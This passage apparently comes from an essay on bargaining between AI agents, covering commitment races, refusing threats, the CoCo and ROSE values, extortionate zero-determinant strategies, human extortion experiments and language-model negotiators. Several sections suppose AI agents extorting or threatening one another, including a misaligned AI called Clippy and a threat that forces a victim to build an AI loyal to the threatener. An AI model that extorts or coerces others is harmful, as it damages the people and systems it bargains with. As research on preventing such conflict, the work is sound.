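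An agent can protect itself by refusing to find out what the other side has committed to, because a commitment can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. In the game of chicken, a blindfolded driver can't see the other driver throw their steering wheel out of the window, so the blindfolded driver has no reason to swerve, but also can't avoid the crash.

Another remedy is to add exceptions to a commitment, such as "unless the other side has already committed to something worse". The agent still has to think of the right exceptions beforehand. While doing so, it may realise that a certain kind of partner will never back down, and be tempted to make an exception for that partner. A third proposal is to require a delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can withdraw after seeing what the other has done. The agents might then race over their decisions to withdraw.

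### The case that refusal ends the race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. If A accepts unfair demands no more often than the acceptance formula allows, B gains nothing by committing early, because A's response doesn't depend on when B committed.

Samin applies this even to a rock painted with a demand for $9 out of $10. A responder who follows the formula accepts the remaining dollar just rarely enough that whoever put the rock there would have done better to demand an even split. If responders always gave in to rocks, people would send more of them. Companies already do something similar when they send customers to staff who have no authority to offer a refund.

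A critic replied that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill. If so, an agent can gain by making itself look like a boulder. Samin's answer depends on where the boulder came from. Swerving for a natural boulder doesn't cause more boulders to roll. But if someone built the boulder, or turned into one, because they expected drivers to swerve, then swerving rewards them, and Samin would treat the boulder as a threat. This distinction is sensible, but to use it, the driver has to tell which kind of boulder it is before it's too late to swerve.

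### What if the threatener expected someone else?

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni objects that A's policy deters B only if B chooses its own policy in response to A's. B may have committed to its demand before it knew how A would behave. The demand can then be a good bet when B makes it and still turn out badly for both.

Suppose B has to commit without reading A's code, and A will in fact accept (9, 14) 66 percent of the time, which makes the demand worth 11.96 to B on average. If B thinks there is more than a 2 percent chance that A always gives way, B expects to do better by demanding (9, 14) than by accepting (12, 12). B's suspicion is wrong, but if B acts on it, A expects 8.66 instead of 12, even though A's policy makes the demand unprofitable for B. If A refused every unfair demand, B would have to think the chance that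 A always gives way was more than two thirds before making the demand, but A would get only 8 whenever B made it anyway.

DiGiovanni sees no reason for A to be confident that B will look at A's policy before committing. A deliberately keeps its own policy independent of B's to avoid exploitation, and B may do the same, reasoning that many agents will comply with an unconditional demand. If both do this, they are back in a simultaneous game of chicken.

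Some decision theorists favour agents that are updateless, meaning that they act on the policy they would have chosen before learning the facts of their situation. Such an agent doesn't have to hurry to make commitments, because it can work out later what it would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as those of an agent that had never heard of a particular bargaining solution. But an updateless agent that ignores what it knows about another's demands still has a reason to demand a lot if it initially expected the other to give way, and nothing ensures that two such agents started with the same expectations.

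The descending list has this problem too. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, faces a misaligned one called Clippy. They could avoid a fight by both using such lists. But Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without the lists, and expects Friendly to demand more with them, so Clippy refuses to use them. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but Clippy might find the promise hard to verify.

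B might try to out-think A by inspecting A's idea of fairness and punishing A for every step away from (9, 14), so that A does best by adopting B's idea. A could then punish B for doing this, and so on. Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to refuse this contest. If A turns down the bad deal however elaborate B's reasoning is, B gains nothing by being more sophisticated. His critics accept that an agent can do this, but they point out that A loses too and ask why most powerful AIs would refuse. An AI that initially believes most others will study it and adapt to it has a reason to be stubborn about its own demands.

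The philosopher Derek Parfit described the danger in 1984. In his example, you and I live on a desert island, and neither of us can hide what sort of person we are. You become someone who always carries out threats, and you use a bomb to force me to work for you. I free myself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since you would now gain nothing by threatening me. One day you forget that I have changed and threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. I refuse, and we die. Parfit thought it was rational for me to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it when the threat came. Yudkowsky and Samin would judge the refusal as part of a policy that usually prevents threats. On either view, the policy doesn't protect me from someone who overlooks it.

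### Reasons refusal might win out

The argument so far treats the threatener and the target alike, but several differences between them could favour refusing to give in. Targets all benefit when threats are unprofitable, so they may be able to cooperate with each other. Agents that make threats may also meet many partners with built-in defences against exploitation, and waste resources fighting them. Other agents might also join forces against the threateners.

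DiGiovanni adds that a wider range of agents accepts fair demands than unfair ones, because fair demands are symmetric in some sense, and that evolution tends to select for symmetric ideas of fairness. He expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but thinks people are too confident about why. AIs with unusual values might mind conflict much less than humans do, and might have learned to bargain against very different partners.

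Extreme demands should be rarer when conflict is ruinous, though an agent who is very optimistic that the other side will give way may still make them. In Samin's version of chicken, where each driver loses 100 in a crash, going straight is better than swerving only if the other driver is more than 95 percent likely to swerve. In the four-round game, where A still gets 8 if its demand fails, a bare demand is justified if B is more than 25 percent likely to give way.

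People often give in to threats, and society still works. Most would probably pay a ransom for a relative, but kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. Some researchers take this as evidence that AIs with human-level judgement would cope with threats too. Others worry that AIs could copy our tendency to give in while facing threats that humans have never faced, such as a demand that the victim build a new AI loyal to the threatener.

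An agent might also avoid studying potential enemies until it has found a good bargaining policy. This would give it time to think without learning anything that tempts it to give in.

Nobody has derived a policy of refusal from a general theory of rational choice, or proved that powerful agents would converge on such a policy. Yudkowsky acknowledges a basic structural problem that he doesn't know how to resolve, and says he was describing properties that a solution should have. Equilibrium analysis can't settle whether to refuse, because giving in to (8.1, 14.6) and agreeing on (12, 12) are both equilibria of the program game.

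### When is a demand a threat?

You make a threat when you say you will harm someone unless they comply, even though carrying it out would leave you worse off and you would do it only to influence them. If you would do the same thing anyway for your own benefit, telling them about it is a warning. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying is giving a warning, because the bank would rather have the house than an unpaid loan. An owner who ignores this warning as if it were a threat will lose the house.

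Punishment by the state is harder to classify. Imprisoning a thief costs money and may do nothing to recover what was stolen. But the state may still benefit from punishing the thief because it deters other people. Whether the prospect of prison is a threat or a warning depends on whether we count that effect on others.

An agent can also turn a threat into a warning by changing its own preferences. Suppose B rewrites itself to enjoy harming anyone who refuses its demands. Harming them is then in B's interest, even though B made the change only to gain an advantage. Samin would still call this a threat. To apply his test, A needs to know why B has its preferences, and A may not be able to learn that from B's code.

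The definition has a more serious problem in an ordinary bargain, where it can count both agents' refusals as threats. If A refuses (9, 14), A loses 1 and B loses 6. A refuses only because a policy of refusing influences partners like B, so its refusal is a threat. If B refuses (12, 12), each agent loses 4, and B has the same motive, so its refusal is a threat too. If both agents have a rule against giving in to threats, each has grounds to ignore the other's.

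A and B disagree about what each is entitled to, so we can't use entitlements to decide who is threatening whom without taking a side. For example, saying that A is only defending a fair division assumes A's view of fairness.

### The CoCo value

In some theories of fairness, threats help determine what each agent deserves. The cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value explicitly works this way. It applies when the agents can transfer to each other something they both value equally, so that their payoffs have a common unit.

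As *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) explains, we can divide any two-player game into two parts. If an outcome gives A a payoff of a and B a payoff of b, then

- in the cooperative part, each gets (a + b)/2
- in the competitive part, A gets (a − b)/2 and B gets (b − a)/2

Adding the two parts gives back a and b. In the cooperative part, the players want the same thing, so they pick the outcome with the largest total. In the competitive part, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each gets the most it can guarantee against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. The CoCo value is the sum of the two results.

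In the asymmetric game, mutual cooperation gives the largest total, 24. The cooperative part of the CoCo value splits this equally, so each player gets 12. In the competitive part, A tries to get as far ahead of B as possible, and B tries to prevent this. Both defect throughout, which leaves A with 8 and B with 4. Half of A's 4-point lead is added to A's share and subtracted from B's, so the CoCo value is (12 + 2, 12 − 2), or (14, 10). The agents reach it by cooperating in every round and having B pay A 2. They can't reach it without payments, because B can get at most 9 when A gets 14.

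The 2011 article gives an example in which the payment goes the other way. The outcome with the largest total is worth (600, 80), so the cooperative part gives each player half the total, or 340. The competitive part favours the first player by 100, which makes the CoCo value (440, 240). The first player therefore pays the second 160 of its 600, even though it has the advantage in the competitive part.

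We get the same answer when each agent first chooses what it will do if bargaining fails, and the two then split the gain over that fallback equally. Since they know the split will follow, each chooses the fallback that puts it furthest ahead of the other. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, observe that all the major solutions of this type, including ones by Nash and Harsanyi, coincide when two players know all the payoffs and can make such payments.

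The drawback is that agents gain by finding new ways to hurt each other. Diffractor gives an example in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. If you acquire an option that you don't care about, but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value entitles you to $500 more, even if you never use the option. In the original four-round game, penalising B by 1 in each round of mutual defection moved the CoCo value from (12, 12) to (14, 10), although the agents never defect.

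Diffractor traces the problem to one of the axioms behind the CoCo value, that an agent should never do worse because it has gained more options. This axiom fails in the game of chicken. If your car never had a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. People may make allowances for someone who can't help hurting them, but they don't owe the same to someone who chooses to. So once you have a steering wheel, your opponent can reasonably ask you to swerve some of the time, and the extra option can leave you worse off.

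One way to drop the axiom is to set the fallback to what each agent would do for its own benefit if negotiations failed, which game theory calls an equilibrium. The agents would again split the gain over this fallback equally. In the asymmetric game, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so the result is still (14, 10). But many games have several equilibria, and each leads to a different split. If A has a button that harms B and doesn't affect A, A is indifferent to pressing it, so pressing it and leaving it alone can each be part of an equilibrium.

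A commenter defended the harsher fallbacks, arguing that agents are free to choose any policy for when bargaining breaks down, including driving straight in a game of chicken. It is therefore not absurd for them to choose a fallback for its effect on the bargain. The commenter also suggested using whatever tends to happen when bargaining fails, but agents that usually agree will have little evidence about that.

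### The ROSE value

In 2022, Diffractor proposed a replacement called the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction". The simplest case has two players, Alice and Bob, where Bob acts and Alice can only pay him. Suppose Bob has these options:

| Bob's action | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $40 |
| Y | $60 | $30 |
| Z | −$100 | $20 |

Y has the largest total payoff, $90. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob just enough to choose Y instead of X, his favourite. She pays him $10 (and perhaps a cent more), which leaves her with $50 and Bob with $40. This result is the same whether or not action Z is available. Under the CoCo value, Bob gets $60 if Z isn't available and $105 if it is, because he can threaten Alice with it.

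Diffractor wanted a solution in which small changes in payoffs have small effects. This rules out assuming that Bob will choose his favourite action if they fail to agree, and splitting the gain from there. That method would give Bob $60 whether or not he has Z. But if his enjoyment of Z rose to $40.01, Z would become his favourite and the fallback would be terrible for Alice. Bob's share would then jump from $60 to about $115 because of one cent.

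In this simple case, Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five conditions. The deal must be efficient, each player must get at least what they can secure alone, redundant actions must make no difference, Bob must never lose by having more options, and buttons that destroy payoffs at no cost must have no effect. The proof works like this for Alice and Bob:

1. Give Bob a button that yields ($50, $40), plus any of his actions that leave Alice with at least $50. Since the total can't exceed $90 and Bob can secure $40, the solution must be ($50, $40).
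2. Let Bob destroy any amount of either player's payoff. By the condition on such buttons, the solution stays the same.
3. Add X and Z. Bob could already produce the same payoffs by pressing the first button and destroying some of the money, so these actions are redundant.
4. Take away all the buttons, leaving the original game. Bob can't gain from having fewer options, but he can still secure $40 with X. So he gets $40, and efficiency gives Alice the other $50.

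The result can look harsh. A commenter imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, she gets it for a cent, which doesn't cover his ingredients. If those cost $1, he should make a deal with her before baking. Alice could promise him $1.01 or, if there is a 50% chance she will want the bread, $2.02 payable only if she does.

When both players can act, a random draw decides who has the initiative. The player with the initiative picks an action, assumes that the other will respond selfishly, and offers the smallest payment that would make the other maximise their total payoff instead. The other player then proposes the outcome with the largest total payoff of any outcome, gives the first player as much as it could have gained through its action and offer, and keeps the rest. The ROSE value is each player's average payoff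 over the two possible results of the draw.

In one round of the asymmetric game, A defects if it has the initiative. B would get 1 by defecting too, so A gives B 1 to cooperate and keeps 4 of its 5. B instead proposes that both cooperate, for a total of 6, with A still getting 4 and B getting 2. If B has the initiative, it can extract 3 by the same method, leaving A with 3. Averaging the two cases gives A 3.5 and B 2.5. Treating the four rounds as separate games gives (14, 10) again.

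The ROSE value is linked to Armstrong's point. Over four rounds, the claim that favours A most is (16, 8), and the one that favours B most is (12, 12). If each agent gets only what the other's claim allows it, A gets 12 and B gets 8, which wastes 4. Splitting those 4 equally gives the ROSE value, (14, 10). It therefore starts from the outcome that gives neither agent a reason to exaggerate, then recovers the waste. Splitting the waste would give an agent a reason to exaggerate if it could skew its claim, but here the rules of the game determine the claims.

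For more than two players, Diffractor first tried combining the two-player values with the Shapley value, a standard method for sharing a group's gains. This failed when one player was a bomb that preferred to explode and needed $1 not to, because its share was too small to stop it from exploding. Diffractor therefore put the players in a random order and had each extract what it could from those after it. For games with payments, Diffractor proved that the resulting value is efficient, changes smoothly with the payoffs, ignores costless and unconditional harm, and gives everyone at least what they can secure alone. It is less clear whether this is the only reasonable value of its kind for games where both sides can act. Diffractor later found a proof along the lines of the simple case, but wasn't entirely satisfied with its axioms.

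### Several answers to one game

Without payments, the agents need another way to compare gains. Diffractor uses the slope of the Pareto frontier at each point as an exchange rate. A point is a solution if, at its exchange rate, both agents fall equally far short of the best each could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal.

We can apply this to the original four-round game as a bargaining problem with a no-deal outcome of (8, 8). The most either agent could get is 14⅔. One solution is (12, 12), where both agents fall 2⅔ short of that maximum and the corner of the frontier allows an exchange rate of one to one. On the side of the frontier that favours B, A gives up 3 units for every 2 that B gains. At (11⅓, 12⁴⁄₉), A falls 3⅓ short and B falls 2²⁄₉ short, and these shortfalls are equal at that rate. So this point is also a solution, and so is its mirror image, (12⁴⁄₉,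 11⅓).

A and B could therefore agree to use this method and still disagree about which of the three outcomes is fair. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over the solutions, and repeating this if necessary, hoping that each round reduces the amount at stake, but admits the idea is incomplete. Diffractor also hasn't proved that every game without payments has a solution of this kind.

All the solutions are at least as good for each agent as tossing a coin to decide who gets their best deal, which here is worth 11⅓ to each. The solutions also don't change if failing to agree becomes worse, unless the old fallback was limiting what one side could demand. For example, two people who have settled on a plan may be able to keep it even if they then learn that failing to agree would kill them both.

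### Threats that depend on what the victim does

Giving A a button that harms B whatever B does doesn't change the ROSE value. If A has the initiative and presses it, B's best selfish payoff falls, but so does the joint total, so A can't extract any more than before. If the harm instead happens only when B resists, it lowers B's best selfish payoff without affecting the joint total when B complies, so A can extract the difference.

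This is why penalising B for mutual defection moved the ROSE value as much as the CoCo value. Starting from the original game and again treating each round separately, we can compare what different powers to harm B are worth to A:

| Harm A can do to B in each round | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (12, 12) | (12, 12) |
| 1, whatever B does | (14, 10) | (12, 12) |
| 10, whatever B does | (32, −8) | (12, 12) |
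| 1, only if B defects | (14, 10) | (14, 10) |
| 10, only if B defects | (22, 2) | (16, 8) |

The ROSE value limits the damage in the last row because A can't extract more than the 5 a round it could get without payments, and B has the initiative half the time. The value of a conditional threat depends on what A can gain from B's surrender, and making the harm worse beyond that point doesn't help. If both agents develop perfect threats like this, Diffractor expects each to have a roughly even chance of winning outright.

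Diffractor left these conditional threats as an open problem in 2022. In a later comment, Diffractor reported that one attempted replacement had the same weakness, and that another provably avoided it but still needed a lot of work. The comment didn't include the construction or the proof.

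## What happens when agents cannot read each other's code?

If A can't read B's program, it can judge B only by what B does. In a single encounter, A sees B's move too late to respond, but over many rounds each agent can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. The game has to be long and have no known last round, because otherwise backward induction leads both agents to defect throughout. Payoffs are then easiest to compare as averages per round. Mutual defection gives (2, 2), A's fair point of (12, 12) becomes (3, 3), and B's fair point of (9, 14) becomes (2¼, 3½).

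Repeating the prisoner's dilemma makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't determine how the players divide the gains. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out that each player in a repeated dilemma is tempted to cooperate a little less than the other to get a larger share. In most of the equilibria that repetition creates, one player does better than the other.

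### How one player can dictate the terms

A player can choose a strategy that enforces a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, called these zero-determinant strategies because they work by making a determinant in the game's algebra equal zero.

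The extortionate kind gives its user a fixed multiple of the other player's gain over mutual defection. Suppose B wants to gain twice as much as A. It can follow this rule:

- If A cooperated in the last round, cooperate with probability 7/8.
- If A defected in the last round, defect.

We can check this without determinants, because in this game cooperating always costs a player 2 and gives the other 3. If A cooperates in a share y of the rounds, B cooperates in a share ⅞y in the long run. So

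- A gains 3 × ⅞y − 2y = ⅝y
- B gains 3y − 2 × ⅞y = 1¼y

B's gain is twice A's for any y. If A always cooperates, A gets 2.625 a round and B gets 3.25. If A always defects, both get 2. A does best by always cooperating, although this also gives B its highest payoff.

Over four rounds these payoffs would total (10½, 13), halfway between the two fair points. B can also enforce its whole claim by cooperating only three quarters of the time after A cooperates. B's gain is then six times A's, and if A always cooperates, the payoffs per round are (2¼, 3½), which is B's fair point.

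B can't raise the multiple indefinitely, because A needs some reason to cooperate. As the multiple grows, B's best payoff approaches 3⅔ while A's falls towards 2. Press and Dyson also prove that A gains nothing from having a longer memory than B. If B looks only at the last round, any strategy A bases on earlier rounds does no better than some strategy that also looks only at the last round.

A can do better only if B can change its strategy. A can then refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, and hope that B will lower its demand. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game. But if B has fixed its strategy, A's refusal achieves nothing, and B gets its way by not responding, as in a commitment race.

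### Deciding what the other player gets

Another type of zero-determinant strategy can fix the other player's average payoff at any level from 2 (mutual defection) to 3 (mutual cooperation). Suppose B cooperates with probability 0.85 after both cooperated, 0.45 after only one did, and 0.05 after neither did. A then averages 2¼ whatever it does. Each time A cooperates, it loses 2 in that round but gains 2 on average later, because B becomes more likely to cooperate.

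A can do the same to B. To fix B's payoff at 3, A can always cooperate after both cooperated, and otherwise cooperate with these probabilities:

- 0.4 if only A cooperated
- 0.9 if only B cooperated
- 0.3 if neither did

If both agents play this way, A averages 2¼ per round and B averages 3. Over four rounds, that totals (9, 12), which is Armstrong's point. If the game is long enough, the agents can therefore reach this point without reading each other's code or tossing a shared coin.

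Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both know about these strategies might agree to set each other's payoff at the level of mutual cooperation. Neither could then gain by defecting, since neither controls its own payoff. But the payoffs give neither player a reason to keep the agreement, because either could lower the other's payoff without losing anything. Critics found the same weakness in Armstrong's proposal.

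### The descending list as a strategy

The extortionate line passes through mutual defection. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied strategies whose line passes through mutual cooperation instead. They call such a strategy generous if its user bears more of any loss than the other player does. In this game the line is

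other player's payoff = 3 − χ × (3 − own payoff),

where χ is a number between 0 and 1. It plays the same role as the penalty rate.

Yudkowsky's example of a descending list, (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), lies on a line of this kind, with χ equal to one half. For A, whose fair point is mutual cooperation, the corresponding strategy is almost a mirror image of the extortionate one:

- If B cooperated in the last round, cooperate.
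- If B defected in the last round, cooperate with probability 1/8.

If B always cooperates, both get 3. If B always defects, A gets 1.75 and B gets 2.375. B therefore does best by cooperating, just as it does best against the list by agreeing with A.

The parallel also holds when both agents use such strategies. The milder B, with a fair point of (11, 12⅔) and a penalty rate of one half, can enforce its own line by cooperating with probability 11/12 after A cooperates and 1/24 after A defects. The two lines cross where A averages about 2.56 and B about 2.78. Multiplied by four, these averages give (10.2, 11.1), the same deal their programs calculated from their lists.

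But a generous strategy can leave A with less than the 8 it can secure alone, which A's list never does. Against a partner that always defects, the generous A gets the equivalent of 7 and the defector gets 9½. An agent that allows this is exploitable by Yudkowsky's definition. A could protect itself by giving up on a partner that hardly ever cooperates, but then it would no longer be enforcing the line.

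B also has to discover A's terms by playing. It sees that A usually defects after a defection but sometimes cooperates, and it may need many rounds to work out which strategy gives it the highest payoff.

### Which strategies spread in a population

Stewart and Plotkin asked what happens when players copy the strategies of more successful players. They call a strategy robust if a single player with a different strategy has no better chance of taking over the population than it would have by luck alone. When differences in payoff have only a weak effect on who copies whom, a zero-determinant strategy is robust if its line passes through mutual cooperation and

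χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1),

where N is the size of the population. The threshold is about 0.58 for ten players and 0.51 for a hundred, and it approaches one half as the population grows. The rate in Yudkowsky's example just misses it.

The reason is that a newcomer mostly meets the existing players at first. In a large population, its losses against them count about twice as much as their losses against it. If χ is one half, the existing players lose twice as much as the newcomer, so the two effects cancel. If χ is lower, they lose more than twice as much, so the newcomer can spread despite its own losses.

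When B sincerely claims (9, 14), any common penalty rate above about 0.31 leaves the agents with no deal. So the rates that are safest in Stewart and Plotkin's model are too harsh to allow a deal when the agents seriously disagree about fairness.

Their model also gives A's idea of fairness an advantage over B's. Two copies of B's milder strategy, each favouring itself, would average only 2⅓ against each other, while two copies of A's would average 3. Stewart and Plotkin prove that a generous strategy can replace any zero-determinant strategy whose line misses mutual cooperation. But all players in the game face the same payoffs, so we can't infer which norm would win when one side has a weaker fallback or gains less from cooperating.

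Extortion does badly in large populations for a similar reason. Two extortioners who use the 7/8 rule cooperate less and less and end up defecting against each other. In simulations that allowed every strategy with a memory of one round, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. Extortioners were common only when populations were very small.

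These results depend on which other strategies are present and what players know about them. *The Art of War* cites a finding by Adami and Hintze that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations, but can work well if players can identify an opponent's type and treat their own type differently. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, 2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performed well in all of them.

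### How people respond to extortion

In theory, the best response to a fixed extortionate strategy is to cooperate every time. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this with 60 students, who each played 60 rounds for money against a computer program. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. There were four programs, two extortionate and two generous, and a student could earn the most against any of them by always cooperating.

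The extortionate programs beat their human partners but made less money than the generous ones:

| Program | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | €0.237 |

Students cooperated 34.2 percent of the time with extortioners and 67.7 percent of the time with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortioners refused to cooperate at all. This cost them money, but it cost the program more. Against the strong extortioner, cooperating 10 percent less often cost a student about €0.011 a round and the program about €0.029. The program's rule largely fixed that ratio by tying each loss for the student to a larger loss for the program.

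Such resistance makes sense against a person who might relent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people still resist when they know they are playing a machine. They used the two strong programs from the earlier experiment with 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether students knew that their partner was a computer. Each player earned 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

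When students knew they were playing a program and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.943 a round and the generous one 2.263. Students cooperated about as often with both, 68 percent of the time with the extortionate program and 65 percent with the generous one. In the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.127, more than it could have got from mutual cooperation. But when students didn't know they were playing a program, the generous one earned more, even over 500 rounds. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs did equally well.

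Extortion worked only when the game was long and the human player knew the opponent was a machine. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine, and that they need many rounds to learn how a partly random strategy works. The experiment can't show whether people cared less about fairness or just saw no point in trying to discipline a computer.

People also become more extortionate when they have a reason to outdo their partner. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had students play each other for 49 rounds. In some pairs, one or both players could win a €10 bonus for finishing at least 10 percent ahead. Players cooperated 55 percent of the time without a bonus, but only 35 percent with one. Several players without a bonus behaved much like Stewart and Plotkin's generous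 strategies, while in games with a bonus both players defected in almost half the rounds. Partners often retaliated against extortionate players, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. The extortioners earned less from the game itself than the generous players and came out ahead only because of the bonus.

The chance to retaliate therefore doesn't reliably bring people back to equal terms. A partner who also gains something outside the game, such as a bonus for winning, may find it worthwhile to accept the punishment. The paperclip seller had the same problem with a buyer who could go next door.

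### Learning agents that were trained apart

In all these experiments the game is the same for both players, so equal treatment is an obvious standard. Stastny and colleagues seem to have been the first to test directly what happens when learning agents follow different norms in a game without such a standard. They note that earlier work on bargaining between learning agents hadn't paired independently trained agents.

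They used four games. In two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, everyone can recognise the cooperative outcome. In the other two, the players can cooperate on different terms. One of these was the repeated choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), and the other was a new version of the coin game. A "cooperation" coin in the new version pays out only if both players step on it at the same moment, and it benefits one of them more. A "disagreement" coin pays only the player of its own colour.

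Some agents followed the utilitarian norm, and the others followed an inequity-averse norm, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from the total reward. In the new coin game, the utilitarian norm requires players always to take the cooperation coin, while the inequity-averse norm allows the disadvantaged player to take its own coin from time to time without punishment.

Each agent learned to cooperate under its norm and to punish a partner who didn't. In the two games with a single cooperative outcome, agents that had never trained together usually cooperated when paired. In the other two games, these pairs did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a norm, and much worse if they didn't.

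Agents did badly in the new coin game partly because they mistook disagreement for cheating. When an agent took a coin for the sake of equality, its partner could classify this as defection and punish it. In the simpler game, the agents didn't punish each other, but they had no way to respond to the disagreement, so they kept choosing different options and getting nothing.

The researchers also tried a learning method called LOLA, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. LOLA has no explicit norm, but separately trained pairs of LOLA agents still settled on different efficient outcomes in the game with (4, 1) and (2, 2). When the researchers mixed the pairs, the agents clashed. Incompatible norms can therefore emerge from training even if nobody chooses them.

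### What flexibility gains and costs

To reduce these clashes, Stastny and colleagues gave some agents both norms. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is following the other norm. If so, the agent picks again at random from the norms it accepts. It punishes its partner only for actions that fit neither norm.

The paper's appendix reports how well this worked in the new coin game. A score of 1 means that the pair did as well as possible by one of the two norms, and 0 means that cooperation failed completely. The rows show the norms of the player in one role and the columns those of the player in the other:

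| | Utilitarian | Inequity-averse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian paired with an inequity-averse agent scored only 0.12, but when the two swapped roles they scored 0.92. This is probably because the norms clash only when each favours the player who holds it. If the player who benefits more from the cooperation coin cares about equality, and its partner cares only about the total payoff, each is willing to give the other more than the other asks for.

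Flexibility raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second player had both norms, and to 0.91 when the first player did. As in the simpler game, the two sets of norms only needed to overlap.

The flexible agent loses out because it ends up following an inflexible partner's norm. In the game with (4, 1) and (2, 2), suppose player 1 is flexible and player 2 accepts only the inequity-averse norm. Player 2 then gets 2, where a utilitarian player 2 would get 1, and player 1 gets 2 instead of 4. A developer who expected their agent to meet flexible agents would therefore have a reason to make it inflexible.

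Stastny and colleagues also show that some version of this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose player 1 sticks to a policy aimed at (4, 1) and player 2 sticks to one aimed at (2, 2), where two players following the same norm would be in equilibrium. Player 1 can't get more than 2 against player 2's policy, because its best reply to that policy is the one that leads to (2, 2). By the same argument, player 2 can't get more than 1 against player 1's policy. Together they get at most (2, 1).

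This ceiling is Armstrong's point for the two norms. A policy that reliably does better than this against partners with different norms stops being an equilibrium, and others can exploit it. The players could reach the ceiling with a shared random draw that selects (4, 1), (2, 2) or failure with equal probability. The inflexible agents in the experiment had no shared draw and got close to nothing.

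The flexible agents exceeded the ceiling by giving way completely without imposing any penalty. Under Yudkowsky's rule, player 1 could still accept (2, 2) some of the time, but not so often that player 2 gains by refusing (4, 1). If player 1 accepts (2, 2) in just under half of encounters and otherwise holds out for (4, 1), player 2 averages slightly less than the 1 it would get by accepting (4, 1). Player 1 also averages slightly less than 1, instead of the 2 it would get by giving way every time.

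That is a large loss if player 2 will never change. It's worth accepting only if the penalty influences how people build player 2 or what player 2 learns. Stastny and colleagues imagine companies that train their agents separately and then deploy them. A penalty that appears only after deployment would come too late for the first encounter, though it could still affect the next version of the agent.

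The agents in the experiment had correct information about each other's rewards, and penalties would also require this information. The researchers admit that this is unrealistic, because people have reasons to misreport what they want. They suggest training agents to discuss the principles behind different norms, and perhaps resolve disagreements that way, instead of switching between norms written in advance.

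### Language models as negotiators

Recent work has moved from small learning agents to language models that negotiate in ordinary language. These models can give reasons and explain what they consider fair, which might help them settle disagreements about norms. Results so far suggest that they reach deals easily but don't protect their own interests well.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people with agents based on GPT-4o (2024) and with statistical agents built for the task. The statistical agents gained most. The language models could do as well as people, but they made concessions to get their offers accepted, while people mostly proposed trades within limits of fairness. The study warns that conceding too readily invites exploitation, as it did for Stastny and colleagues' flexible agents.

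Agreement is also a poor sign that a deal is good. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested language models as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. The models agreed easily but had much more difficulty reaching deals that captured the available gains and split them evenly. These two failures were separate, so a model that wasted little of the gains could still divide them very unequally.

A model may identify what its partner wants and still fail to use this information. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were given information about the other side's preferences. The models described these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. They often offered what the other side valued without asking for something valuable in return. When they had to state what they wanted for each concession,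 their individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

Cosentino and colleagues also found that the opening offers heavily influenced the final agreement, more than the models' real interests did. If a model moves towards whatever its partner asks for first, the partner has an incentive to exaggerate by starting with an extreme demand. A descending list removes this incentive.

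It's less clear where a language model's idea of fairness comes from and how stable it is. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) summarises work by Bhattacharya and colleagues finding that fairness in bargaining emerges from a model's initial training on text, but that nothing explicitly guarantees it. It also cites a study by Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi in which unfair conduct was associated with prompts that told models to maximise their reward aggressively. Third-party enforcement helped only partly. Models trained on similar text might therefore share a fairness norm by default, but lose it when users tell them to win.

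These studies examine how well language models bargain, whereas Stastny and colleagues deliberately paired agents with different norms. The language model studies make the danger of conceding too easily more plausible for current systems, but they don't show how often two models would fail to agree because each considers a different deal fair, or whether a penalty would stop a model from exaggerating.

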